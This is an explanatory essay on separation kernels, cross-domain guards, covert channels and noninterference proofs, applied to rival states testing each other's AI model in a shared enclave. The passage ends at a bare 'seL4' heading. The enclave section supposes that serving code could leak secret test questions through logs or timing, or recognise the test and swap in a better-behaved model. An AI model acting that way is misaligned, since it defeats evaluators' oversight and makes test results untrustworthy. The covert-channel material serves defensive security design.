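# Separation kernels and cross-domain guards as precedents for running rival states' code in one enclave

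## What problem did military multilevel security face, and how does a shared enclave resemble it?

Multilevel security (MLS) means handling information of several classification levels in one computer system without letting it reach people not cleared for it. Defence agencies began working on the problem in the late 1960s, when computers that many people could use at once began to replace single-user machines. That work led to separation kernels and guards. A separation kernel is a small kernel (the innermost, most privileged part of an operating system) that divides one machine into isolated partitions and permits only the information flows listed in its configuration. A guard stands between two networks and inspects, alters or blocks each message that passes. Both let programs share equipment or exchange data when the people responsible for one program have no reason to trust the other.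 Rival states would need something similar if they ever placed their code in a single protected machine, for example so that one could test the other's AI model.

### An office with two networks

A military planning office might have two computers on every desk, one attached to a Secret network and the other to an unclassified one. The planners need weather reports and delivery dates from the unclassified network for their secret plans. Sometimes they also need to send a fuel order to a civilian supplier without sending the plan that explains it. If nothing connects the two networks, somebody carries files across on a memory stick. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Department of Defense briefing (Adam, 2024), links that habit to data spills, malware and data theft.

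Each network in this office is a security domain, meaning a set of systems under one security policy and one administering authority. Adam's examples range from SIPRNet, the American military's Secret network, to the control bus inside a vehicle. A cross-domain solution (CDS) is an approved system that gives access to different security domains or moves data between them. Some of these systems transfer no files, and instead send keystrokes and mouse movements down to the lower network and bring a picture of the screen back up. A guard passes the data itself, which is harder.

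Armed forces had rules for secrets long before they had computers. Landwehr (1981) describes the American rules for computer scientists in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*. Every piece of information has a classification level: unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, in rising order of the harm that disclosure would do. A person's clearance is the highest level at which investigators consider them trustworthy. Officials may also place information in compartments, such as NUCLEAR, and a reader then needs clearance for the level and for every compartment on the label. One label therefore outranks another only if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. Sometimes neither label outranks the other. Papers marked SECRET, NUCLEAR and SECRET, SUBMARINES have the same level, but clearance for one gives no right to read the other.

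### Why a cleared program is the main threat

These rules worked tolerably well for paper documents because tools such as pencils are passive. A text editor, however, can copy a document without its user's knowledge. The user has usually not written the editor, and its author may have added a few lines of code that copy whatever it displays into a file the author can read. Security engineers call a program that does something useful while also leaking data a Trojan horse. A trap door is a related trick, a hidden piece of code that skips the security checks when it receives a special input.

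In 1972 a panel of experts examined the problem for the US Air Force. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), explained that the usual defence was to clear everybody who used a machine to the level of the most secret information on it. This defence treated every user as loyal by definition. It was also expensive, and it could not work for machines that the Air Force wanted to open to uncleared users. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", somebody with a legitimate account who writes a program to seize control of the operating system. Teams of friendly attackers had tried this on existing systems, and the panel knew of none that had failed. Anderson doubted that a failed attack would prove much, since the result depends on the attackers' skill. Clearing users gave no protection against the manufacturer, which wrote and maintained the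 operating system and could leave a trap door in it.

Karger and Schell (2002) ranked the dangers similarly in *Thirty Years Later*, their look back at an early security evaluation of Multics, a time-sharing system with better protection than its contemporaries. The evaluators had found serious flaws, but Karger and Schell considered it much more important that malicious software had subverted the protection mechanism itself.

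A program normally runs with the rights of the person who starts it. A computer can turn away an uncleared spy at a terminal, but it will let a Trojan horse read Top Secret files if a Top Secret user starts it. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* describes an attack in which a user with a Secret clearance tricks a better-cleared colleague into running such a program. Ordinary operating systems could usually keep users' programs from damaging one another, but they had no defence against this attack. Neither did ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation designed for classified work in the late 1960s. It ran at several sites in the Pentagon and refused to open any file above the user's level. Landwehr pointed out that a Trojan horse could still copy what it had legitimately read into an existing unclassified file.

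### No read up, no write down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical treatment of the subject at MITRE, a research corporation that worked for the Air Force. The model that they developed over several reports closes the gap with two rules:

- No read up: a program may read only information at or below its own level.
- No write down: a program may write only to places at or above its own level.

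L(x) denotes the level of x. If a program p reads file a and writes file b, the rules require L(a) ≤ L(p) ≤ L(b), so L(a) ≤ L(b). Information therefore stays at its level or moves up, whatever the program does in between. Suppose a planner in the office above runs a doctored editor at the Secret level. The editor may open the secret plan and the unclassified weather report, and may save to a secret folder. If its hidden code tries to save a copy of the plan to an unclassified folder, the system refuses, even if nobody knows the editor was doctored.

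The second rule blocks the fuel order, because sending it to the supplier is a write down, however harmless the contents. Bell and LaPadula therefore allowed for "trusted subjects", programs exempt from the second rule because someone is satisfied that they will not abuse the exemption. Landwehr complained that the model gives little guidance on which programs deserve it. He thought the model's main fault was what it forbids, because the restrictions left builders to choose between a crippled system and heavy reliance on trusted programs. A guard that passes the fuel order is a trusted program in this sense.

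To enforce the rules, Anderson's panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must resist tampering, run at every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel took Honeywell's GCOS III operating system as an example. No one could certify it as a reference monitor, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and it suspended the hardware's check on memory addresses for most of its own work.

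Even a good checker is not enough if information can go around it. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, illustrates this with a bureaucracy. Untrusted clerks sit in separate offices according to their level, and folders are kept in separate vaults. A sentry in the hallway lets each clerk fetch folders from vaults at or below his level and deposit them in vaults at or above it. Even a perfect sentry is useless if the offices have connecting doors. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold, so in Rushby's building it includes the walls as well as the sentry.

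### Lampson's confinement problem

The two rules govern files and other things designed to hold information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked what else could carry information. He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program written by someone else, and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data back to its author. A system can block the obvious routes, such as writing a file or sending a message. But the service could also encode a few bits in its bill. It could open and close a file that the author's program keeps trying to open, signaling a one or a zero by whether each attempt gets a "file in use" error. Or it could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk traffic while another program on the same machine read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

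Lampson used the term covert channel for a path like the last one, which carries information although nobody meant it for communication. He classed the file trick separately, as a storage channel, but the term covert channel now usually covers both. Noise from other programs lowers the channel's rate but does not close it, because the two ends can use an error-correcting code as long as the service has some effect on the machine's performance.

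Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything the service feeds into these channels. The customer computes the bill from a published formula, and the operating system slows the service down or adds spurious disk traffic until its behaviour matches what the customer specified. Where that is too inefficient, Lampson suggested that the customer accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

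Rushby's clerks can leak in the same way while the sentry watches. Suppose a filing clerk works inside the unclassified vault, which holds 26 folders of different sizes. A Secret clerk comes in six times and asks for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest. Each visit is a permitted read down. Taken as positions in the alphabet, the six numbers spell ENIGMA, which the filing clerk can write in a new unclassified folder.

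### Three historical answers

Anderson's panel wanted one operating system to enforce all the security levels for all users, with the software part of the reference monitor in a "security kernel" at its centre. This would let people with different clearances share files and programs on a single machine. The Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA paid for prototypes, and several larger projects followed, including Honeywell's SCOMP. In 1981 Landwehr reported that designers had trouble separating the security functions of a general-purpose system from everything else. Their kernels were fairly large and slow, and most of the finished systems had poor response times or awkward interfaces. Size was the worse failing, because a kernel was supposed to be small enough for people to examine all of it.

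An agency can instead buy separate machines for each level and join them at one point with a guard. Secret and unclassified programs then share no processor, memory or disk, so the channels that run through shared hardware disappear, leaving only the traffic through the guard. Rushby (2008) explains in *Separation and Integration in MILS* that guards exist to let information flow to a lower level once something has reviewed or changed it. A mistake there can release a secret. Duplication is also expensive. Anderson's panel counted separate computers, protected terminals and the clearing of all staff among the costs at the time, and guessed that its development plan might save 20 to 40 percent of what the Air Force spent on running computers for classified data.

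The separation kernel design again uses one machine but gives the kernel a much smaller job, which is to keep partitions apart without regard to classification levels. Small trusted programs in their own partitions make the security decisions. This approach is known as MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security), and Rushby illustrated it with a device that encrypts messages before they go out on an open network. The device must leave addresses readable so that the network can route the messages. If engineers write it as a single program, they have to trust the whole program and the operating system beneath it. In the MILS version, one partition receives plain messages and another transmits encrypted ones, with no direct path between them. Data goes through an encryption component, and addresses go through a small bypass that admits only what looks like a valid address, at a low rate.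 Those two components and the layer beneath them need close scrutiny. The receiving and transmitting software can be ordinary commercial code or even hostile code, though hostile code could still try to hide a few bits in the addresses.

### Two rivals in one enclave

Now suppose two rival states agree that one may test the other's AI model. The owner, whose model is being tested, brings the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the serving code that loads them and answers requests. The evaluator, who tests the model, brings secret test questions and a harness, the program that puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. The owner will not send the weights to the evaluator's computers, because the evaluator could keep a copy. The evaluator will not send the questions to the owner, who could train the model to pass them. So both sides load their code and data into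 an enclave.

An enclave is an execution environment whose memory is protected by the processor, so that neither the operating system nor the people who run the machine should be able to read or alter its contents. Attestation is how the hardware reports which code an enclave is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and each side can compare the fingerprint with that of the code it agreed to. Attestation establishes which program is present but not whether it is harmless, which is hard to determine if the other side will not show its source code.

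Each party therefore has to guard against the other's code. The serving code closely resembles the cleared Trojan horse, because it must read the test questions to answer them and could hide them in a log or in the timing of its replies for its owner to collect later. It might also recognise the test and substitute a better-behaved model. The harness doesn't need access to the weights, but it shares a machine with code that does, and it could leak what it learns through the test results. These results are like the bill in Lampson's note, because the parties need them but either program might hide extra information in them. Lampson mentioned only briefly that the service also needs protection from the customer, since it may be proprietary or hold private data, but a shared enclave must provide that protection too.

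In military terms, the weights would go in a compartment labelled OWNER and the tests in one labelled EVALUATOR, with neither label outranking the other. The model's answers depend on both, so they belong in both compartments, and no one on either side is cleared for both. If the builders applied "no write down" strictly, nothing could leave the enclave, not even the word "passed". Releasing any useful result therefore requires an exception to the rule, as with the fuel order. In the planning office, one authority can decide who grants the exception. Military links sometimes need more than one approval, and Adam mentions deployments with several authorising officials and exchanges with coalition partners, but those officials serve one government or its allies.

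| | Military multilevel system | Enclave shared by rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machine? | The defence agency or an ally | One of the rivals or an outside host, whom the other side need not trust |
| Who sets the policy? | One authority, or an alliance that has agreed on a policy | Both sides by negotiation; neither can overrule the other |
| Which way must secrets not flow? | Down, from a higher level to a lower one | Either way: weights to the evaluator, tests to the owner |
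| Who may be malicious? | A user or a program's author, within an organisation that is otherwise loyal | Either state, through the code it supplies, and possibly the host |

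## How does a separation kernel keep two programs apart on one machine?

A separation kernel makes one computer behave like several separate computers, joined only by the connections its builders declared. Rushby proposed it in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) after studying the security kernels of the 1970s. The designers of those kernels wanted one kernel to enforce "no write down" on every program, but they kept having to make exceptions.

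### Why security kernels needed so many exceptions

Rushby's simplest example is the print spooler, the program that holds documents until the printer is free. If the spooler and all its files are Top Secret, a user with a Secret clearance can't look at his own waiting document, even to see whether it has printed. Builders therefore usually gave each waiting file its owner's level and ran the spooler at the highest level, where it could read them all. But the spooler has to delete each file after printing it, and deleting a Secret file from the Top Secret level counts as writing to a lower level, so the builders exempted the spooler from the rule against doing that.

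KSOS, a security-kernel operating system of the period, needed such exemptions for its spoolers, backup programs and parts of its network software. Showing that the system was secure meant examining the kernel and all the exempt programs together. Rushby wrote that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove!" because no existing model stated what requirements the exempt programs had to meet.

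The trouble was worse in the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages to the more classified system passed freely, but a security officer reviewed messages going the other way on a screen and decided whether to release them. The designers built the guard on KSOS, whose kernel allowed information to flow only from lower to higher classification, so programs exempt from that rule had to handle the guard's most delicate task, releasing messages downward. Landwehr had already reported that verifying those programs took far more effort than planned.

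Rushby blamed the decision to impose one rule on the whole system. A printing service must put the right classification on each cover page and never mix two people's documents, while a file service has different duties. He suggested that designers start by imagining that hardware is free. Each user gets a private machine with a single line to a shared file server. Those machines can run any software, because no line connects one user's machine to another's. Only the file server has to enforce the classification rules, and it runs a single program. A printer server can be added with its own lines, including one for asking the file server to delete what it has printed. Engineers can state exactly what that request does, which is much easier than working out what a spooler might do with general permission to write to files of lower classification.

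Separate machines are expensive, so Rushby then put all the components back on one processor, under a kernel whose only task is to hide the sharing. No component should be able to tell whether it has a machine to itself. Even the file server needs no special privileges from the kernel. Such a kernel resembles a virtual machine monitor, the software that runs several simulated computers on one real one, but it need not copy the real hardware exactly, and it must supply the declared communication lines. Rushby and Randell (1983) distinguished separation, which is the kernel's task, from mediation, which is the checking of what passes along the lines. They complained that earlier designs had given both tasks to a single mechanism.

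In 1984 Rushby arranged the system in three layers, with the separation kernel at the bottom, a manager for each shared resource above it, and the applications on top. Each resource that serves several security levels has its own reference monitor to do the checking. He explained why one monitor is not enough with his earlier example of a bureaucracy of clerks. If the building has a single outside telephone line, an operator has to identify callers and connect them to an office of the right level, because the hallway sentry's rules cover only folders.

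The building's layout can also replace some checks. If a Secret clerk has one door that leads only to the vaults he may read from and another that leads only to the vaults he may deposit in, nobody needs to check him in the hallway. A designer can therefore enforce a rule by fixing the connections before the system starts, or by checking each request as it arrives. Fixed connections suit simple systems. With either method, the trusted computing base consists of the kernel and the few partitions that perform trusted functions.

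### What the kernel does while the machine runs

Engineers at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment wrote the kernel that inspired Rushby, the Secure User Environment (SUE), for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. SUE took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Later kernels do more, but their method is similar. It is easiest to follow with two programs that have reason to distrust each other, such as the owner's serving code and the evaluator's harness.

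Before the machine starts, engineers write a configuration that lists the partitions, the memory and devices that belong to each, the length of each one's turn on the processor, and the channels between them. The kernel reads this list at start-up. In a static design, nothing in it can change afterwards, so the harness cannot request more memory or a new channel.

The processor's hardware enforces the memory boundaries. Its memory management unit checks every address a program uses against the region assigned to the current partition. If the harness tries to read memory that holds the weights, the hardware blocks the read and hands control to the kernel. The kernel runs in a privileged mode, in memory that neither program can reach.

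The SUE let each program run until it chose to give up the processor. This was acceptable because the whole machine did one job, and a program that never gave up the processor would only make the device unreliable. But Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues (2008), in *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing*, point out that a program can send a one or a zero by stopping early or late. Under a fixed schedule, a program can't choose when its turn ends. If the serving code has a turn of ten milliseconds and finishes in four, the processor idles for the other six. Boettcher and colleagues suggest a compromise in which partitions with similar security attributes share a fixed turn and divide it flexibly among themselves.

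When a turn ends, the kernel has to remove one program from the processor and put the other in its place:

1. A timer interrupts the serving code and starts the kernel.
2. The kernel copies the contents of the processor's registers, its small internal stores, into a save area that belongs to the serving code's partition.
3. It clears any shared storage in which the serving code could have left data.
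4. It sets the memory management unit to the harness's region.
5. It loads the registers from the harness's save area, and the harness continues from where it stopped.

The third step is the hardest to do completely, because modern processors keep recently used data in caches, and a program can sometimes infer what the previous program did from how fast memory responds.

Devices can undermine memory protection because many use direct memory access, reading and writing memory without passing through the checks that apply to programs. A program controlling such a device could make it fetch another partition's data. The SUE's designers banned direct memory access and relied on special hardware to recover the lost speed. A machine that runs a large AI model can't ban it, because its accelerators use it to move data. In 2008 Boettcher and colleagues expected new processors to solve this problem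 by checking devices' accesses too. The SUE otherwise treated devices like memory, assigning each one permanently to a single partition. When a device signaled that it needed attention, the kernel only passed the signal to the device's partition.

To send a message, a program asks the kernel to deliver it along a declared channel. Ordinary operating systems often keep messages in a common pool and tell the receiver where to look, which is unsafe when the receiver might look elsewhere in the pool. Rushby preferred that the kernel copy the message from one partition into the other. Hardware could instead move a piece of memory from the sender to the receiver, but the kernel would then have to clean it before every reuse. He also kept message queues out of the kernel. A sender waits until the receiver takes its message, and if an application needs a queue, a separate partition can provide one.

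These restrictions exist so that people can examine the whole kernel. If each operation takes only a few instructions, the kernel can ignore interrupts while it works, and a reviewer can read it as a single sequential program. In 1984 Rushby estimated that an embedded system's kernel needed no more than a couple of hundred machine instructions. In 2008 Boettcher and colleagues wrote that a kernel typically had a few thousand lines of code, compared with at least ten thousand for the partitioning kernels in aircraft, which protect against faults more than against spies.

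### The encryption device in full

The SUE's designers built it for encryption devices like the one that Rushby later used to illustrate MILS. Engineers call the side that handles readable text red and the side that faces the network black. The device must never let readable user data reach the network. It has four components, and for outgoing messages the permitted flows are these:

| From | To | Allowed? | Reason |
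|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Cipher | Yes | The cipher encrypts everything that it passes on |
| Red | Bypass | Yes | The network needs a readable address |
| Cipher | Black | Yes | The contents are now encrypted |
| Bypass | Black | Yes | The bypass has checked the address |
| Red | Black | No | Readable data could go straight to the network |

Suppose the planning office sends its fuel order through this device. The red software receives the message and sends the order to the cipher and the header, which contains the supplier's network address, to the bypass. The bypass checks that the header looks valid and forwards it. It can also forward only the destination, since the black software can build a new header around it. The black software joins the address to the encrypted order and sends both.

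Now suppose an enemy wrote the red software. It can read every message, but the hardware stops it from writing to the black partition's memory. If it sends the text of the order to the bypass, the bypass rejects it for not looking like a header. It could still send valid headers that contain a code. With 16 valid destinations, each choice carries up to four bits, so ten messages a second carry up to 40. At that rate, an accomplice watching the network could receive a 32-character password in under seven seconds. If the bypass lets the destination change only once a minute, the same password takes about an hour. The leak never stops entirely, and Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple bypass could reduce it to an acceptable level. The cipher's path can also carry a code, because encryption alone does not hide a message's timing or length.

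Enemy code on the black side could lose messages or send them to the wrong place, but it could not read them, because it receives only addresses and encrypted text. So only the kernel, the hardware, the cipher and the bypass have to be trusted.

Classification labels can't express this device's rule. If L(x) is the level of x, the path through the bypass requires L(red) ≤ L(bypass) and L(bypass) ≤ L(black). This implies L(red) ≤ L(black), so a kernel that enforces labels would let red write directly to black, the one flow the designers have to prevent. A separation kernel can allow both steps through the bypass and forbid the direct flow because its configuration lists each channel separately.

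### Designing in two levels

MILS turned this way of working into a general method, which Boettcher and colleagues divide into two levels. At the upper level, designers draw a policy architecture, a diagram of boxes and one-way arrows in which information can flow only along the arrows. They ignore the overhead of extra boxes here, so they can split a component whenever that makes the trusted parts simpler. At the lower level, they decide which boxes will share hardware.

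Let A(P) be the memory that belongs to component P. No two components' memories overlap. An arrow from P to Q in the diagram is a channel, which lets Q read one part of A(P), called the port. Each component may read its own memory and the ports of channels that lead to it, but may write only to its own memory. Each channel is therefore one-way, and two-way communication needs two. The black component can't read anything in A(red), because no channel leads from red to black.

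A separation kernel is one of several ways to implement the diagram on real hardware. The boxes can have separate processors. They can also take turns on one machine that is thoroughly wiped between uses, as mainframe operators did in the 1960s. Encryption can keep the boxes' data apart when they share a disk or a wire. Reviewers can sometimes do without a separation kernel by analysing all the programs in advance and showing that none leaks to another, but Boettcher and colleagues consider that unsuitable for proprietary software. The same problem would arise with rivals who won't show each other their code.

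In *Compositional Assurance for MILS*, Rushby calls the trusted boxes in the diagram "operational" components, and calls the components that share the hardware safely, such as the kernel, "foundational". The hope was that companies would sell both kinds already evaluated. A builder would then have to show only that the chosen operational components together achieve the system's overall policy and that the foundational ones, as configured, enforce the diagram.

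People who work on MILS ask four things of any component that enforces a rule, and abbreviate them as NEAT. *Multiple independent levels of safety and security* (2005), a military communications paper, lists the four, and doc.surf's *Multiple independent levels of security* defines each one. The bypass shows what they mean in practice:

- Non-bypassable: red has no other route by which a header could reach black.
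- Evaluatable: the bypass is small and simple enough for people to examine to the standard that its job demands.
- Always invoked: it checks every header, and doesn't approve the first and wave the rest through.
- Tamperproof: no unauthorised program can change its code, its settings or its data.

These extend the three requirements that Anderson's panel set for a reference monitor. In 1984 Rushby observed that only one of the three, correctness, depends on the monitor itself, and that the other two depend on its surroundings. In a MILS system, the kernel and its configuration therefore have to make the bypass tamperproof and block any route around it, while the bypass's developers have to make it simple and correct.

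### Least privilege and circular flows

On a basic separation kernel, if partition B may write to partition C, then every program in B may write to everything in C, which can be more access than those programs need. *A Least Privilege Model for Static Separation Kernels* (Levin, Irvine and Nguyen, 2004) adds a second table to the configuration. The first table lists which partitions may exchange information, and the second lists which running programs may read or write each resource, such as a buffer. This applies the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the rights its job requires.

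Levin and colleagues give the example of a system that releases classified text to an unclassified partition. A program in partition A puts the selected text in a buffer, and another copies it to partition B, where a third searches it for forbidden words and puts whatever passes into a buffer for clean results. A release program in partition C reads that buffer and writes to a receiving buffer in the unclassified partition D. The second table lets the release program read only the clean results and write only to the receiving buffer. Even if somebody tampers with it, it can't fetch the original documents from A or write anywhere else in D. It is the only program in the chain that can write to a lower classification level. The word search can't release anything, so it needs less trust, and Levin and colleagues treat its verdict as advice. The two tables show which program could leak a secret,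 but someone still has to decide whether a given text is safe to release.

Levin and colleagues also considered circular flows, in which information may pass from partition A to partition B and from B to A. Unless reviewers examine all the code that could send information back, they have to assume that anything in either partition can reach the other, so the two count as one partition for security purposes. The designers should therefore begin with a basic set of flows that contains no circles. In symbols, if i ⇒ j means that information can get from i to j, directly or through other partitions, then i ⇒ j and j ⇒ i may both hold only when i and j are the same partition. Any program that uses a flow outside this set counts as a trusted subject and needs enough scrutiny to be trusted with the information at both ends.

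An AI evaluation needs data to flow both ways, because the harness sends questions to the serving code and the serving code sends back answers. Under this rule, the two partitions count as one unless a program that both sides trust controls the flow in at least one direction.

### Where the kernels went

In 2004, Levin and colleagues listed American projects that planned to use separation kernels, including the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the C-17 transport aircraft and a family of military radios. Four years later, Boettcher and colleagues added the Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyers and the Army's Future Combat Systems, some of them still at the proposal stage. These systems had a fixed set of programs, which suits a configuration that doesn't change while the machine runs.

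Commercial kernels include Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY and Wind River's VxWorks MILS. Parkinson (2016), writing from Wind River, says such a kernel must keep data apart, limit flows, hold each partition to its scheduled time and stop a failure in one partition from affecting another. Green Hills's multicore version, INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, can switch schedules while running, which makes it less static than the SUE. The company acknowledges that the system must remain secure before, during and after each switch.

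A MILS label reveals fairly little about what is inside a product. *MILS Architecture*, from the European research project EURO-MILS, noted that companies had sold products under the MILS name since the mid-2000s, although no standard defined what a MILS kernel must do. The design method survives, at least on paper. The Digital Twin Consortium's *MILS Architectural Approach Whitepaper* (2024) still covers the policy architecture first and then the platform, starting with the separation kernel.

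### The objection from the security-kernel school

Some developers of security kernels thought that MILS had only moved the difficulty elsewhere. Aesec's *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017) makes this case most fully. Aesec is Roger Schell's company, and it sells GEMSOS, a security kernel that competes with separation kernels. Schell had worked on the early evaluation of Multics. GEMSOS labels information and enforces the classification rules on every program, so even an application with serious flaws can't write secrets to a lower classification level. A separation kernel has no labels. Aesec argues that every trusted application on it therefore needs its own proof of security, that each combination of applications needs another, and that few commercial programmers will ever have the skills to produce these proofs.

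*Security notes* (Yodaiken, 2007) reports that David Bell, who co-wrote the two classification rules, warned that two systems may each be secure enough alone but fail when connected. The MILS plan to assemble systems from separately evaluated parts depends on avoiding this failure.

Aesec has a product to sell, but Levin, Irvine and colleagues (2007) reached a partly similar conclusion in *Analysis of Three Multilevel Security Architectures*. Evaluators can check a security kernel's policy once, together with the kernel. A separation kernel enforces whatever policy its configuration contains, so evaluators can't check the policy until the configuration is written, and they must check again whenever it changes. Levin and colleagues also criticised MILS designs that route all traffic between partitions through one trusted program, because a fault in that program exposes everything. They did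 find that fixed allocation of memory and time makes covert channels easier to avoid than in a security kernel that allocates resources as it runs. They preferred security kernels and their own least-privilege design to MILS, though they had no measurements of performance or covert-channel leakage.

The MILS side answered that a label policy suits only some systems. Randell and Rushby, in *DSS, Then and Now*, accepted that policy can go in the kernel when there is only one policy. The encryption device has several, because the cipher, the bypass and the ban on a direct channel each contribute a different one. Vanfleet and Beckwith (2004), in *High-Assurance, Real-Time MILS Architecture*, argued more practically that MILS drastically reduces security-critical code, so reviewers can examine what remains much more closely.

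Each side is right about the systems it had in mind. When hundreds of users at several security levels share files, a kernel that enforces labels handles most of the access control once, for every application. It helps little in a guard or an encryption device, because the important flow is one that the labels forbid. The ACCAT Guard's builders, for example, had to circumvent the main rule of the kernel they used.

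A shared enclave is much closer to the guard, because no useful result can leave it without an exception to the labels. But Aesec's complaint about configurations applies especially to rivals. The configuration would define what each government's code may read and where it may write, and engineers from both sides would have to re-examine it after every change.

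## What do the proofs of separation establish, and what do they leave out?

A configuration provides protection only if the kernel enforces it. Testers can try only a small share of what a hostile program might do, so since the late 1970s researchers have tried to prove mathematically that kernels keep programs apart. They write a model of the kernel, define separation precisely, and show that every possible run of the model meets the definition. This is feasible because separation kernels are small. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017), in *High-Assurance Separation Kernels*, compared twenty of them, and every one whose size they could find had fewer than ten thousand lines of code.

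Attackers have broken systems with published security proofs. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues give three reasons: the logic was wrong, the assumptions were unrealistic, or the proven property was weaker than people thought. Computers now check the logic line by line, so most remaining doubt is about the assumptions and the property.

### Noninterference

The standard definition of separation is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer proposed in 1982. One program does not interfere with another if nothing it does can change what the other observes. To check a particular run, an analyst deletes everything the first program did and runs the rest again. If the second program then observes anything different, information passed to it from the first.

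In symbols, let α be a list of actions by all the programs on the machine, and let run(α) be the state that the machine reaches after them. Let view_v(s) be everything that program v can observe in state s. Let purge(α, v) be α without the actions of any program that the policy forbids to send information to v. The machine satisfies noninterference if, for every v and every α,

view_v(run(α)) = view_v(run(purge(α, v))).

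This test is stricter than the classification rules. The Secret clerk who spelled out ENIGMA by his choice of folders never broke "no read up" or "no write down". But the office still fails the test, because without his six visits the filing clerk in the unclassified vault would have had nothing to copy.

### When data must pass through an intermediary

The encryption device also fails the test, even when it works correctly. Its red software, which handles readable text, is not allowed to send to its black software, which connects to the network. The test therefore deletes everything red did, leaving black with nothing to transmit. Any working guard would fail for the same reason.

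Rushby's definition of 1992, intransitive noninterference, solves this. The name refers to the fact that red may send to the bypass and the bypass may send to black, but red may still not send to black directly. Suppose four things happen in this order:

1. Red gives the bypass a header.
2. The bypass forwards that header to black.
3. Red gives the bypass another header.
4. Black transmits a packet.

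The analyst works backwards from the end, keeping a set of programs whose earlier actions could still have reached black. At first the set contains only black, so step 4 stays. The analyst removes step 3, the unforwarded header, because red may not send directly to black and the bypass does nothing afterwards. Step 2 stays because the bypass may send to black, and the bypass joins the set. Step 1 stays because red may send to the bypass. Black must observe the same things with or without the unforwarded header.

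Write u → w if u may send directly to w, and let every program be able to send to itself. Let S(α, v) be the set of programs that could influence v during the list of actions α. For the empty list, S(empty list, v) = {v}. If program u performs action a before the list α, then S(aα, v) is S(α, v) with u added if u → w for some w in S(α, v). Otherwise, S(aα, v) = S(α, v). The new purge keeps an action only if the program that performed it is in S(β, v), where β is the list from that action onward. The rest of the definition stays the same.

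The definition places no limit on what the intermediary lets through. Enemy code on the red side could still hide 40 bits a second in its choice of addresses, because the addresses go through the bypass. NICTA's *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification* (2013) gives the example of a malware filter between the internet and a work partition. A proof about the kernel can show that downloads must pass through the filter, but not that the filter recognises malware.

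The proof also takes the configuration as given. In *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, Levin, Nguyen and colleagues leave that configuration's correctness to people outside the evaluated product.

### The Greve-Wilding-Vanfleet theorem

Noninterference covers runs of any length, so analysts usually prove conditions on one step of the machine and extend the result to longer runs by induction. *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy* (Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet, 2003) gives the one-step condition that the American industry adopted. It divides memory into segments and assigns them to partitions. Under its separation theorem, a segment's contents after one step can depend only on its previous contents, which partition was running, and any of that partition's segments that the policy allows to influence it.

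Rockwell Collins (2004), the avionics company where Greve and Wilding worked, published the theorem in full. Let m be any segment, and let m(s) be its contents in state s. Let dia(m) be the segments that may directly influence m, let cur(s) be the partition running in state s, and let segs(p) be the segments of partition p. Take any two states s and t that satisfy these conditions:

- cur(s) = cur(t).
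- m(s) = m(t).
- x(s) = x(t) for every segment x that belongs to both dia(m) and segs(cur(s)).

Then m(next(s)) = m(next(t)), where next gives the state after one step.

Suppose m is a buffer in the black partition and red is running. No red segment belongs to dia(m), so the list in the third condition is empty. The two states may therefore contain entirely different red data and the black buffer will still end up the same, so red can't put its data there in that step.

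Rockwell Collins reported that the theorem is enough to prove that data can't enter or leave a partition without permission. It was also enough to prove a result about a firewall application. In *Remarks on the GWV Firewall* (2010), Van der Meyden gave a more general version of the firewall result. In *An Analysis of the GWV Security Policy*, Alves-Foss and Taylor had to resolve several ambiguities in the original paper's model and explanation.

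Zhao (2015) reports in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* that any system that satisfies the theorem also satisfies Rushby's noninterference. The theorem applies only to kernels that have a strict, fixed schedule and whose own state doesn't depend on what the partitions do. Its inventors later wrote more general versions for kernels with less rigid schedules.

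### A proof about microcode

Rockwell Collins applied the theorem to its AAMP7G processor, whose built-in separation kernel is written in microcode, the low-level instructions that carry out a chip's ordinary instructions. Its engineers used ACL2, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They wrote an abstract model of the partitioning system and a detailed one that represents each line of the microcode by its effect on the machine's state. The whole model took about 3,000 lines of definitions. They proved that the abstract model satisfies the separation theorem and that the detailed model matches the abstract one.

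The result applies only to configurations that meet the theorem's conditions, and it assumes that the chip's circuits execute the microcode as modelled. *Turnstile* (2007) describes a guard built on this processor. The builders put the core guard function in a separate partition from start-up, auditing and health monitoring so that they could analyse it on its own.

### A hand-written model of C code

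Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B is an ordinary software kernel, and its scheduler was too flexible for the original theorem. Its analysts used a later version, which begins with a graph of all the information flows in the kernel. They compared the kernel with a version of it that may use only the flows in the graph:

system(state) = system*(graph, state).

If the two always give the same result, the graph includes every flow. The analysts could then check the graph against the security policy.

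The ACL2 model of the kernel covers only its hardware-independent C code. Each part of the model corresponds to a part of the source, which helped reviewers compare the two. The hardware-dependent code was reviewed by hand. Murray and colleagues point out that no formal proof connects the model to the program. The C code could contain an error that the model lacks, or a programmer could change the code and forget to update the model.

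### seL4: from specification to C

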